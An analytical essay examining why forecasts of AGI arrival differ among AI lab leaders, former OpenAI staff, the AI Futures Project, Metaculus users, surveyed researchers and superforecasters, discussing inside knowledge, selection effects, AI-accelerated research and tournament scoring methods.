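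The two men had also seen different models, since each had access to his own lab's unreleased work. Morris describes Google as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding years, so perhaps Amodei gave an earlier date because Anthropic had better models. If so, Hassabis's forecast should have moved closer to Amodei's as Google caught up. It did, and he gave his estimate of two to three years in the same month that Google released Gemini 4 Argon, the first of four models that restored its position.

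This is the best evidence here for the inside-knowledge explanation, but the timing weakens it. Hassabis had already brought his forecast forward by three years by June, two months before Google reorganised the lab and while it still looked far behind. Metaculus users had also brought theirs forward by then. The models may have led him to move his forecast one more year, but they can't explain the earlier change.

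### Three people who left OpenAI in 2024

Andrej Karpathy, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ilya Sutskever all left OpenAI between February and May 2024. If inside knowledge explains the dates people give, these three should have given similar dates for at least a year or so after leaving.

By autumn 2025 their dates were far apart:

- Karpathy, a co-founder who had returned for a year to work on its models, told Patel in October that AGI was about a decade away, or roughly 2035. He was using OpenAI's original definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person.
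- Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel in November that a system able to learn as well as a person would take five to 20 years, which means 2030 to 2045.
- Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, said in November that his date was around 2030.

Sutskever, Karpathy and Kokotajlo did not have equal access to OpenAI's work. Sutskever was largely absent from the company after he helped to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and Kokotajlo didn't build models. But Sutskever and Karpathy had the deepest technical knowledge of the three, and they gave the latest dates. If inside knowledge made people expect AGI sooner, they should have given the earliest.

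It is harder to say how far each had moved his forecast. In July 2023, Sutskever co-wrote an OpenAI announcement saying that superintelligence "could" arrive that decade. Someone with a median of 2040 could agree with that, so he may not have changed his mind. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents had basically started working only in December 2025, two months after he gave his date. That change may have brought his date closer. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, as did most of the other forecasters whom FutureSearch followed.

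Perhaps by late 2025 the three no longer knew anything useful that outsiders didn't. The most important secret at OpenAI when they left was probably its work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, within seven months of Karpathy's departure. If inside knowledge goes out of date that quickly, their disagreement in late 2025 is weak evidence of what they believed in spring 2024. But then inside knowledge would also explain little about the forecasts of former insiders, whom journalists often quote as if they still had special access.

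Sutskever has newer private information from unpublished research at Safe Superintelligence, which he founded after leaving OpenAI and has led as chief executive since 2025. His range starts at about the Metaculus median and ends close to the researchers' 2047. This makes him, like LeCun, an exception among lab leaders, but he gave the range a year ago, before most of the breakthroughs of 2026.

### Are the labs already speeding up?

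Lab leaders might have a better reason to expect AGI soon if AI were already speeding up their research. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see how much time it saves the people building the next one, and even insiders disagree about that.

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Figures in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) show how both can be true. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes that were mostly AI's work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But a person still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88% of changes.

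Writing code is also only part of research. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes it four times faster. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of the original time, which makes it about 1.4 times faster overall. If researchers spend the rest of their time waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, even instant coding would make the project only about 1.7 times faster.

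Six weeks after the report, Kavukcuoglu seemed to contradict it. In a Financial Times interview written by Morris, he credited the lab's recent leap in capabilities and its faster releases to self-improvement, meaning AI's help in building its successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But he also said that no big change had made the lab good overnight. He said the lab had chosen what to invest in six or seven months earlier, and those choices had gradually produced results.

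The two accounts may be compatible. AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress continues at its old pace, for instance because each improvement is harder to find than the last. But the sources also had different purposes. A safety report is meant to assess whether a dangerous threshold is near, whereas Kavukcuoglu was promoting new models a month after Alphabet had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day. Either way, outsiders who read only one account would have very different ideas of how close DeepMind was to automating its own research, depending on which one they read.

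Staff surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them, and published the answers in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The staff worked at the same company and were judging the same model, but their estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 times as productive as they would be without it, with a median of 2 times. In April, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about 4 times as productive on average.

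Experiments have found smaller effects. The evaluator METR reported in early 2026 that AI made software developers about 4% to 20% faster. METR thought this was too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that made them do some tasks without it. The study also used models older than Mythos. But people can evidently misjudge how much a tool helps them, even if they use it every day. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

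None of these surveys included a question about AGI dates. But their results suggest that staff at one lab could give very different dates if they disagreed only about how much research has already sped up, since someone who thinks it is going eight times faster has good reason to expect AGI soon.

### Do insiders only disagree about what is missing?

A defender of the inside-knowledge explanation could say that insiders agree about today's models and disagree only about how many breakthroughs AGI still needs. Hassabis said at Davos that it might need one or two more, and listed learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Karpathy also cited the lack of continual learning as a reason to expect a long wait. Sutskever argued that models generalise much worse than people and that the field had to return to research because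 making models bigger was no longer enough. Amodei, by contrast, expects powerful AI if existing scaling laws hold for another year or two.

This is probably a fair description of the disagreement, but it means that inside knowledge explains much less about the forecasts. If insiders share the same facts and still differ by a decade, the difference comes from their judgements about future research, and anyone can read their arguments for those. Access would help if, for example, a lab had secretly solved continual learning, but then we would expect people at that lab to agree on early dates and people elsewhere to be surprised when it released the model.

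Hassabis shortened his estimate from 5–10 years to 2–3 years in nine months. He may have concluded that one of the breakthroughs he thought was missing had arrived, or that AGI didn't need it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he saw difficult but not insurmountable obstacles ahead, which is consistent with either explanation.

### What a few months' head start is worth

Insiders know some things that outsiders can't easily guess. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's chances of having a state-of-the-art model again had "dropped to zero". FutureSearch (2026) was less certain, but its median date for a Google model to top a leading index of AI performance was June 2027, and it gave only about a 10% chance of this happening before 5 January 2027. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and Morris reports that its models were back at the top of AI rankings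 in November. Kavukcuoglu says the lab had made the decisive bets in the spring. Anyone who knew how those bets were going would have had a large advantage over both firms.

But knowing which company will lead is different from knowing when anyone will reach AGI. Google's comeback shocked people forecasting Google's progress. It mattered much less for forecasts of the world's best model, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already close to the level Google reached.

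A head start of six months could still matter a great deal. Between early 2026 and the middle of the year, the Metaculus median moved more than two years earlier. An insider who knew in January what everyone knew in June could have made the June forecast in January. The shift is about as large as the gap between Metaculus and the lab leaders with the earliest dates, so inside knowledge could in principle explain the whole gap. But Hassabis, who should have had this advantage, gave one of his latest dates for AGI that January.

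However, inside knowledge can't explain most of the gap between lab leaders' forecasts and researchers'. Metaculus users as a group have no special access to unreleased models, yet their median forecast is 17 years earlier than the researchers'. Inside knowledge could explain only the remaining two or three years between Metaculus users and lab leaders.

Public measurements make it harder to attribute even those years to secrets. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. This length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026 for public models on newer, harder tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a lab's best unreleased model is six months ahead of the public ones, the trend puts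 it at about 86 hours. An outsider can do this calculation without seeing the model, though an insider has the advantage of knowing whether the model is on the trend.

The advantage of inside knowledge could grow again. METR warns that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure, and that models are already good at the tasks with clear right answers. If outsiders can't test whether an AI chooses experiments well, they will have to rely more on the people who work with it, whose estimates of how much AI helps them already differ severalfold.

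## Why do some outsiders expect AGI sooner than lab leaders do?

Some of the earliest dates forecast for AGI now come from people who don't sell AI models. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo co-founded after leaving OpenAI. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but their median forecasts were later.

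On 10 November 2026 the group brought its dates forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

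All six authors think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their median for it around the end of 2027. Their forecast, like Amodei's, is conditional. It assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although they urge companies and governments to slow it significantly.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) give some of the authors' earlier dates, which show how big the change was. Several of these dates are for an automated coder, an easier milestone than SAR. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

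| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion: 2027 | | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 | | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | SAR: 50% before 2029 | | Automated coder: 60% by January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR: probably in 2027 | SAR: probably in 2027 | SAR: probably in 2027 |

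Lifland changed his forecast the most. In April he gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2030. Seven months later he thought a system that could do all the coding and also choose the research would probably exist by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo moved his date later for more than a year, but has since returned to roughly his mid-2024 forecast.

### What changed their minds

The main evidence cited was a METR report published on 5 November. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Until October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on an index that combines many test scores. Since then they had gained about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95% confidence interval for this speedup ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times, and different assumptions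 about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI's own help with the research. The extra speed is 0.9 of the old pace, so AI's help alone would add 0.72, making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure. In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In a reconstruction of the *AI 2027* scenario, progress reaches that speed only around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies.

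The authors then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

- **February 2027:** keep only the runs of their forecasting model in which AI's help makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The date moves later if the runs must also match a smaller effect in May.
- **July or September 2027:** extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run and what they mean.
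- **July or December 2027:** extend the growth in how much each extra point on a capability index speeds up research.
- **Late 2027:** extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do with little or no help.
- **Mid-2028:** extend staff's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods rely on data about one company. Outsiders can't check much of that data. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that would best help readers judge the main conclusions. Anyone can see the curve behind the 1.9 figure, but they mostly have to trust METR for the 80%.

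Other outsiders thought these conclusions went too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI could run a lab's research and still lack the data to do other kinds of work well, so evidence about SAR may be weak evidence about TED-AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects the automation of AI research much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that it would lead to runaway progress.

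Tadepalli also doubts that AI deserves most of the credit for the faster pace. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In a model he borrows from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. He also distrusts staff estimates of the speed-up, which ran as high as 12 times in informal polls at Anthropic. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its latest AI instead of going back to an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

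His doubts about what caused the speed-up mostly weaken the February 2027 date, which depends on how much of it was due to AI. The extrapolation of research taste requires only that the recent pace continue, whatever caused it. But if extra computing power caused much of the speed-up, Anthropic would have to keep adding it unusually fast to sustain that pace.

### Earlier than which lab leaders?

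TED-AI is fairly close to Hassabis's idea of AGI, since both have to equal the best human experts. The middle of the range he gave in October 2026 is April 2029, more than a year after the AI Futures Project's median for TED-AI. Legg gives 2028 for minimal AGI, which is an easier milestone than TED-AI, yet the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI at least as soon. LeCun and Sutskever gave later dates than Hassabis and Legg.

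The authors expect AGI sooner than the cautious lab leaders do, but not clearly sooner than Altman, Amodei or Musk. Musk expects AI to beat "all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028, which is about when the authors expect TED-AI, and his posts are worded too loosely to compare the forecasts month by month.

This pattern is also recent. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose own medians ran from 2028 to the early 2030s, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that some lab researchers expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the Project did. Outsiders who worry about AI also sometimes disagree with the labs' early dates. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a safety researcher explained why he thought Anthropic's prediction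 would probably turn out to be wrong.

The incentive explanation does not easily account for forecasters who have no models to sell, though they have motives of their own. One member of the AI Futures Project works for an investment firm that backed Anthropic early, as Astral Codex Ten discloses. The group also wants a pause, and a near date makes a pause look urgent. But if that drove its forecasts, the group had little reason to publish its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A main reason for the later date was that the group had come to expect less help from AI before full automation. METR's report then suggested that the group had been wrong to lower this expectation.

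Inside knowledge did play a part in November, because METR passed some of it on to outsiders. The authors moved their dates when they learned what was happening inside Anthropic, which fits the inside-knowledge explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that they could have moved months earlier by believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But Kokotajlo gave dates in the late 2020s long before anyone wrote the report, so METR can't be the reason for those dates.

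### The same question with different respondents

A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, is better suited to testing the selection explanation. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered it. Most had found it through the site's posts on X or its monthly newsletter, according to the research group Epoch AI. The survey used almost the same definition of HLMI as the 2023 survey of published researchers. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, compared with the researchers' date of 2047, and 90% expected it by 2040.

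The wording hardly changed, so different definitions can't explain a gap of 17 years. Ignorance of AI probably doesn't explain it either, since 73% of AI Digest's respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in the field. They stood out because they followed a site about AI progress and chose to spend time forecasting it. Their median was early, and only one in ten expected HLMI after 2040, whereas the published researchers as a group gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by then.

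The surveys were about 15 months apart, which weakens the comparison because researchers can change their minds quickly. Their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another shift of that size would have taken it to 2034 by early 2025, leaving a gap of only four years. But their date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, and the big shift came just after the release of ChatGPT. It would take a second shock of that kind to close most of the gap.

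The question's format also matters. Researchers who had to name a year reached 50% around 2040, not 2047. If AI Digest's respondents also named years, 2040 is the fairer comparison, and the gap falls to ten years before adjusting for when each survey was taken. The surveys also summarise answers differently: AI Digest's 2030 is the median date, while the researchers' 2047 comes from an average of probabilities.

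AI Digest's respondents were also junior. Of those with experience in AI, 80% had five years or less, so some of the gap could reflect career stage. I expect a sizeable gap to remain after these allowances, but the full 17 years is too high an estimate of the effect of selection.

### Safety leaders and a team of accurate forecasters

A February 2026 survey suggests that AI safety leaders as a group are not an exception to the usual order. Leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered it before a summit on existential security, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Although the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%, this date was the same as Metaculus' at the time and close to the middle of the range that Hassabis had given in January.

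The safety leaders may still be a selected group, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of preventing its dangers. Their forecasts were also unusually close together, with the middle half falling between about 2032 and 2037. The middle half of published researchers' 2023 forecasts for full automation ran from about 2045 to after 2120. Full automation is a stricter milestone, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference in spread.

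Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong interest in AI, came first in a major forecasting competition in 2020, 2021 and 2022, according to Longterm Wiki. In January 2023 its members gave AGI about a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A straight line between those points gives a median of around 2042, which is later than lab leaders typically expect but earlier than the dates researchers gave in 2022 (2060) and 2023 (2047).

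The superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, while Samotsvety's members gave it a higher chance by 2030. Both groups had proved their accuracy on other questions, so good forecasting habits don't necessarily lead to late dates. Samotsvety's stronger interest in AI may explain the difference, but the group also answered after ChatGPT came out and used its own definition of AGI.

These groups overlap, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence. Lifland co-leads Samotsvety, co-founded the AI Futures Project and helped to found AI Digest. People who read the same newsletters and comment on each other's drafts can arrive at similar dates without working them out independently.

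### Do people join early or change their minds later?

If a group that follows AI closely forecasts an early date, its members may have joined because they already expected AGI soon, or studying the subject may have led them to that view. Only the first supports the selection explanation. In the second case, the enthusiasts might know more than researchers who haven't thought much about AGI.

A single survey of people who have already joined a group can't show whether they expected AGI early before joining or came to expect it afterward. Researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they join, along with similar people who never join. In a hypothetical example, new subscribers to an AI newsletter give a median date of 2038 when they sign up and 2033 two years later, while the median for non-subscribers moves from 2047 to 2044. The gap was already nine years before the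 subscribers had read anything. It then grew by two years, and only that growth could come from reading the newsletter. A better test would be to pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend a month studying the arguments about timelines.

Nobody seems to have done either on a useful scale. AI Digest opened another survey in 2026, so it could compare the answers of people who took part twice, but it would still lack a group of non-readers. The available evidence is a handful of public histories. Legg, whose date has barely moved since 2011, is the clearest case of joining early. Kokotajlo also published a scenario of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI.

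The AI Futures Project moved its dates years later in 2025 and years earlier in 2026, which shows that committed forecasters do respond to evidence. Others also moved their dates in November. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he was shortening his timelines again, partly because the safety researcher Paul Christiano said in an interview that an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months was plausible. Christiano stressed how uncertain this was, so it isn't his median forecast.

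But all of these people were already following AI closely. Their histories show how interested people react to news, but are weak evidence about whether an uninterested researcher who studied the subject would come to agree with them. Tadepalli suspects the November reaction was partly social, because people moved their forecasts so quickly and so much in one direction. He thinks Google DeepMind's return to the lead that autumn was evidence against the idea that AI's help now decides which lab is ahead, yet far fewer people seemed to treat it as a reason to expect AGI later.

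### Who answered the researchers' survey?

Selection could also have distorted the researchers' dates. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took part in the 2023 survey. The team found similar response rates across most of the groups it compared, so the 2047 date is unlikely to come from, say, one region or career stage answering far more often than the rest.

The check can't detect selection by opinion, because nobody knows what the people who didn't respond believed. Suppose 30% of researchers in every group are fascinated by AGI, and 30% of them respond, compared with only 9% of the others. Every group then has a response rate of about 15%, so the check shows no problem. But the fascinated researchers make up 59% of the respondents, almost twice their share of the field.

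A survey about the future of AI seems more likely to attract researchers who find the subject exciting than sceptics, although some people do answer surveys to object to the hype. If excited researchers expect AGI sooner, as AI Digest's respondents do, the field as a whole would expect it later than 2047, and the gap with outsiders would be wider. Selection by opinion could have made the researchers' forecast too late only if sceptics were keener to respond.

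## Why did superforecasters give later dates than AI experts in 2022?

Researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong, and they don't have to defend their answers. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, used a more demanding method. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other.

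Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk took part in the XPT. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. FRI rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

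The superforecasters' median date for what FRI called "advanced AI" was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. The 25% chance by 2048 that 80,000 Hours quotes for superforecasters comes from the same tournament.

### Scoring a forecast that nobody can check yet

FRI used reciprocal scoring for long-range questions because it couldn't wait until 2060 to award prizes. This method rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) recommends splitting skilled forecasters into two groups and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

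Suppose you expect advanced AI in 2040, but your penalty is the square of the difference between your answer and the other group's median, which turns out to be 2060. Answering 2040 would give you a penalty of 20² = 400 points. If you guessed that the others would be more cautious and answered 2058, the penalty would be only 4. So you have a reason to hide your opinion if you think the other group is wrong. If you think they are careful people with the same evidence, your best guess at their answer is your own date.

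People could also agree on an answer without doing much work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three agree. They could win with any of these answers, including zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they have to do it too in order to win.

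Reciprocal scoring worked well in an experiment on short-range questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast things like COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of that month. They scored one group against what happened and another against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third group no reward for accuracy. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when accuracy was judged on the whole range of each forecast.

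But those participants could look up the latest oil price and expect the panel to have done the same. Nobody has comparable data on when AGI will arrive, so two careful groups could agree and both be wrong. Reciprocal scoring pulls people towards whatever they think others believe, so it discourages an unusually early answer like 2030 as much as an unusually late one like 2150.

### The tournament's results

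Advanced AI meant a single system that could pass four tests much like those on Metaculus, none of which involved a robot. The two-hour Turing test, the wide-ranging questions and the programming problems resemble parts of the general AI question, while Montezuma's Revenge also appears in the weak AGI question. In another question, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The table also includes a survey FRI ran after the tournament. All figures are medians from Hadshar, and "all experts" includes the AI experts.

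| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI: date for a 5% chance | 2035 | 2029 | 2029 |
| Advanced AI: date for a 50% chance | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI: date for a 95% chance | 2120 | 2097 | 2100 |
| *Number who answered* | *32–34* | *23–24* | *9* |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
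| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| *Number who answered* | *27–32* | *12–15* | *5* |
| Later survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Later survey: growth above 15% in a year by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| *Number who answered* | *78* | *58–59* | *23* |

The superforecasters gave later dates or lower probabilities on every question. But only nine AI experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. Replacing two or three of these experts could have moved the medians by years. The wider group of experts gave similar answers, but most of them specialised in other fields.

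The tournament's experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI, so some of the 14-year gap may come from which experts chose to take part.

### The same people, asked a different question

In the later survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Many respondents had not answered the tournament's question about advanced AI, but the median answer among those who had was 2060. They apparently thought a machine could pass all four tests decades before it could replace human workers.

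The superforecasters thought explosive economic growth was even less likely. They gave a 3.8% chance that, by 2070, world output in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%.

AI experts' answers changed in the same way. Their median date for advanced AI was 2046, yet they gave AGI only a 20% chance by 2070, seven percentage points above the superforecasters' figure. From this question alone, the two groups would seem to largely agree that AGI was a long way off.

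The survey answers warrant some caution because FRI didn't score them and participants didn't discuss them. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of the growth milestone by 2070 but 3% by 2100, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The AI experts' figures were even less consistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Hadshar also found that about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

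### Were they later than researchers in general?

The AI Impacts survey, also in 2022, included far more AI researchers than the tournament did. Epoch AI reports that 738 people who had published at two leading conferences took part, or 17% of those invited, and that their median forecast for HLMI was 2059. The superforecasters gave almost the same year for advanced AI.

HLMI is a harder milestone than passing FRI's four tests because it covers every task. A system could pass the tests and still be unable to run a company or repair a roof. Anyone who expects the easier milestone in 2060 should expect the harder one later, so the superforecasters' median for HLMI would probably have been later than the researchers'.

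The superforecasters also thought early dates less likely. They gave the easier milestone only a 5% chance by 2035, while the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, according to Epoch AI's figures. Part of this difference arises because the researchers' figure is an average of everyone's probabilities, so a few people who expect HLMI very soon can raise it. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2029 and the rest thought it impossible by then, the average would be 10% but the median would be zero.

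None of this proves that superforecasters expected HLMI later than researchers did, because nobody asked superforecasters about HLMI. The closest comparison is with the 13% chance they gave AGI by 2070, since that definition also involves replacing human labour. Researchers gave HLMI more than a 50% chance by then. But researchers expected the full automation of labour decades after HLMI, so some of the gap would disappear if the superforecasters had that kind of milestone in mind.

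The two dates may not be independent either. At least one tournament team cited the AI Impacts survey and its 2059 date in its written reasons. Superforecasters who had no strong view could have started from that date, especially if they expected other participants to do the same.

### The arguments for early and late dates

Hadshar quotes at length from the teams' written summaries, which usually don't identify whether an argument came from a superforecaster or an expert. Those who gave early dates mostly pointed to recent progress. Language models had improved quickly, and DeepMind's Gato had shown that one system could do many kinds of task. If scaling laws held, developers might not need any new theory. Some participants also thought it wise to defer to people who had long studied the question, and to Metaculus because of its record.

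Forecasters who gave later dates for AGI replied that people had been working on AI for about 75 years and had repeatedly thought they were close. They mentioned the inventor Ray Kurzweil, some of whose predictions had failed, and said that Metaculus users were too optimistic about technology. LeCun made a similar argument in New Delhi. Past failures are a good reason to distrust confident enthusiasts, but they are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because any technology that takes a long time to invent will have a record of failed predictions until it works.

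Several teams thought larger models would not be enough and AGI would need at least one fundamental breakthrough. Others expected the last part to be the hardest, as with driverless cars, where one team thought the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work. They also worried that developers would run out of training data because most human behaviour had never been recorded.

The teams that expected AGI to require new methods were partly right, because OpenAI's reasoning models were more than larger versions of earlier language models. But the first of these models came out less than two years after the tournament closed. As with LeCun's forecasts, the date depends mostly on how quickly the breakthrough comes.

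Some reasons for late dates had little to do with how hard AGI is. A single system had to pass all four tests, including the game Montezuma's Revenge, and one team doubted that developers with a powerful model would bother to have it play. Another team thought there was more than a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct first, so its latest forecast was "never". But the game probably explains little of the gap with Metaculus, because the weak AGI question also includes it and Metaculus users expected weak AGI even sooner than general AI.

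### Slower growth, later dates

The superforecasters' other answers help to explain their date. FRI also asked both groups to forecast spending on AI training and improvements in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the results of putting these answers into an Epoch AI model that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. The model's median date is 2036 with Epoch's own assumptions, 2052 with the experts' answers and 2065 with the superforecasters' answers.

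The model is the same each time, so the 29-year gap between 2036 and 2065 comes entirely from the assumptions. Epoch expected spending to grow by 34% to 91% a year, whereas the superforecasters expected about 6% to 11%. Spending would take more than six years to double at the superforecasters' highest rate, compared with less than two and a half years at Epoch's lowest.

The result for the superforecasters is also close to 2060, the date they gave directly for advanced AI. Their late date seems reasonable if they expected AI investment to grow at an ordinary pace. The tournament's experts also expected fairly slow growth in spending, about 6% to 20% a year, so the two groups' views were more alike than their dates.

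### Four months of debate

FRI expected the two groups to move closer together, but Avital Morris, writing with FRI, says that on the questions where participants disagreed most, such as human extinction caused by AI, they ended nearly as far apart as they began. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that neither group had materially changed the other's views.

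During the tournament, the spread (standard deviation) of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts rose by 35%. The expert group was so small that one or two people could have caused the increase, but there is no sign that debate brought the experts to a common date.

The debate may not have been very good. A participant who commented on a later blog post said that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction from AI and couldn't absorb them in a few months while working on a dozen other questions.

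FRI tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert 31. By the end, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, but they had hardly changed their views. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the tournament changed so few minds.

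In the follow-up, the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried experts 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of mental work. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Some also thought AI would need strong physical abilities to have such large effects, or that many tasks would still need people.

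The same assumption would explain why superforecasters in the tournament thought explosive growth so unlikely. It would also lead them to give late dates for any milestone that requires AI to change the economy, even if they agreed with the experts about what the next model could do.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would find out for decades whether they were right. They also found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range risk forecasts would be. That weakens reciprocal scoring, because someone who wrongly thinks others agree with them has no incentive to change their forecast.

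### Good Judgment's panel

Around the same time, a second group of superforecasters forecast when AGI would arrive. The foundation Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for these forecasts and for the superforecasters' reviews of a report on AI risk by Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy analyst. According to Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, they first answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

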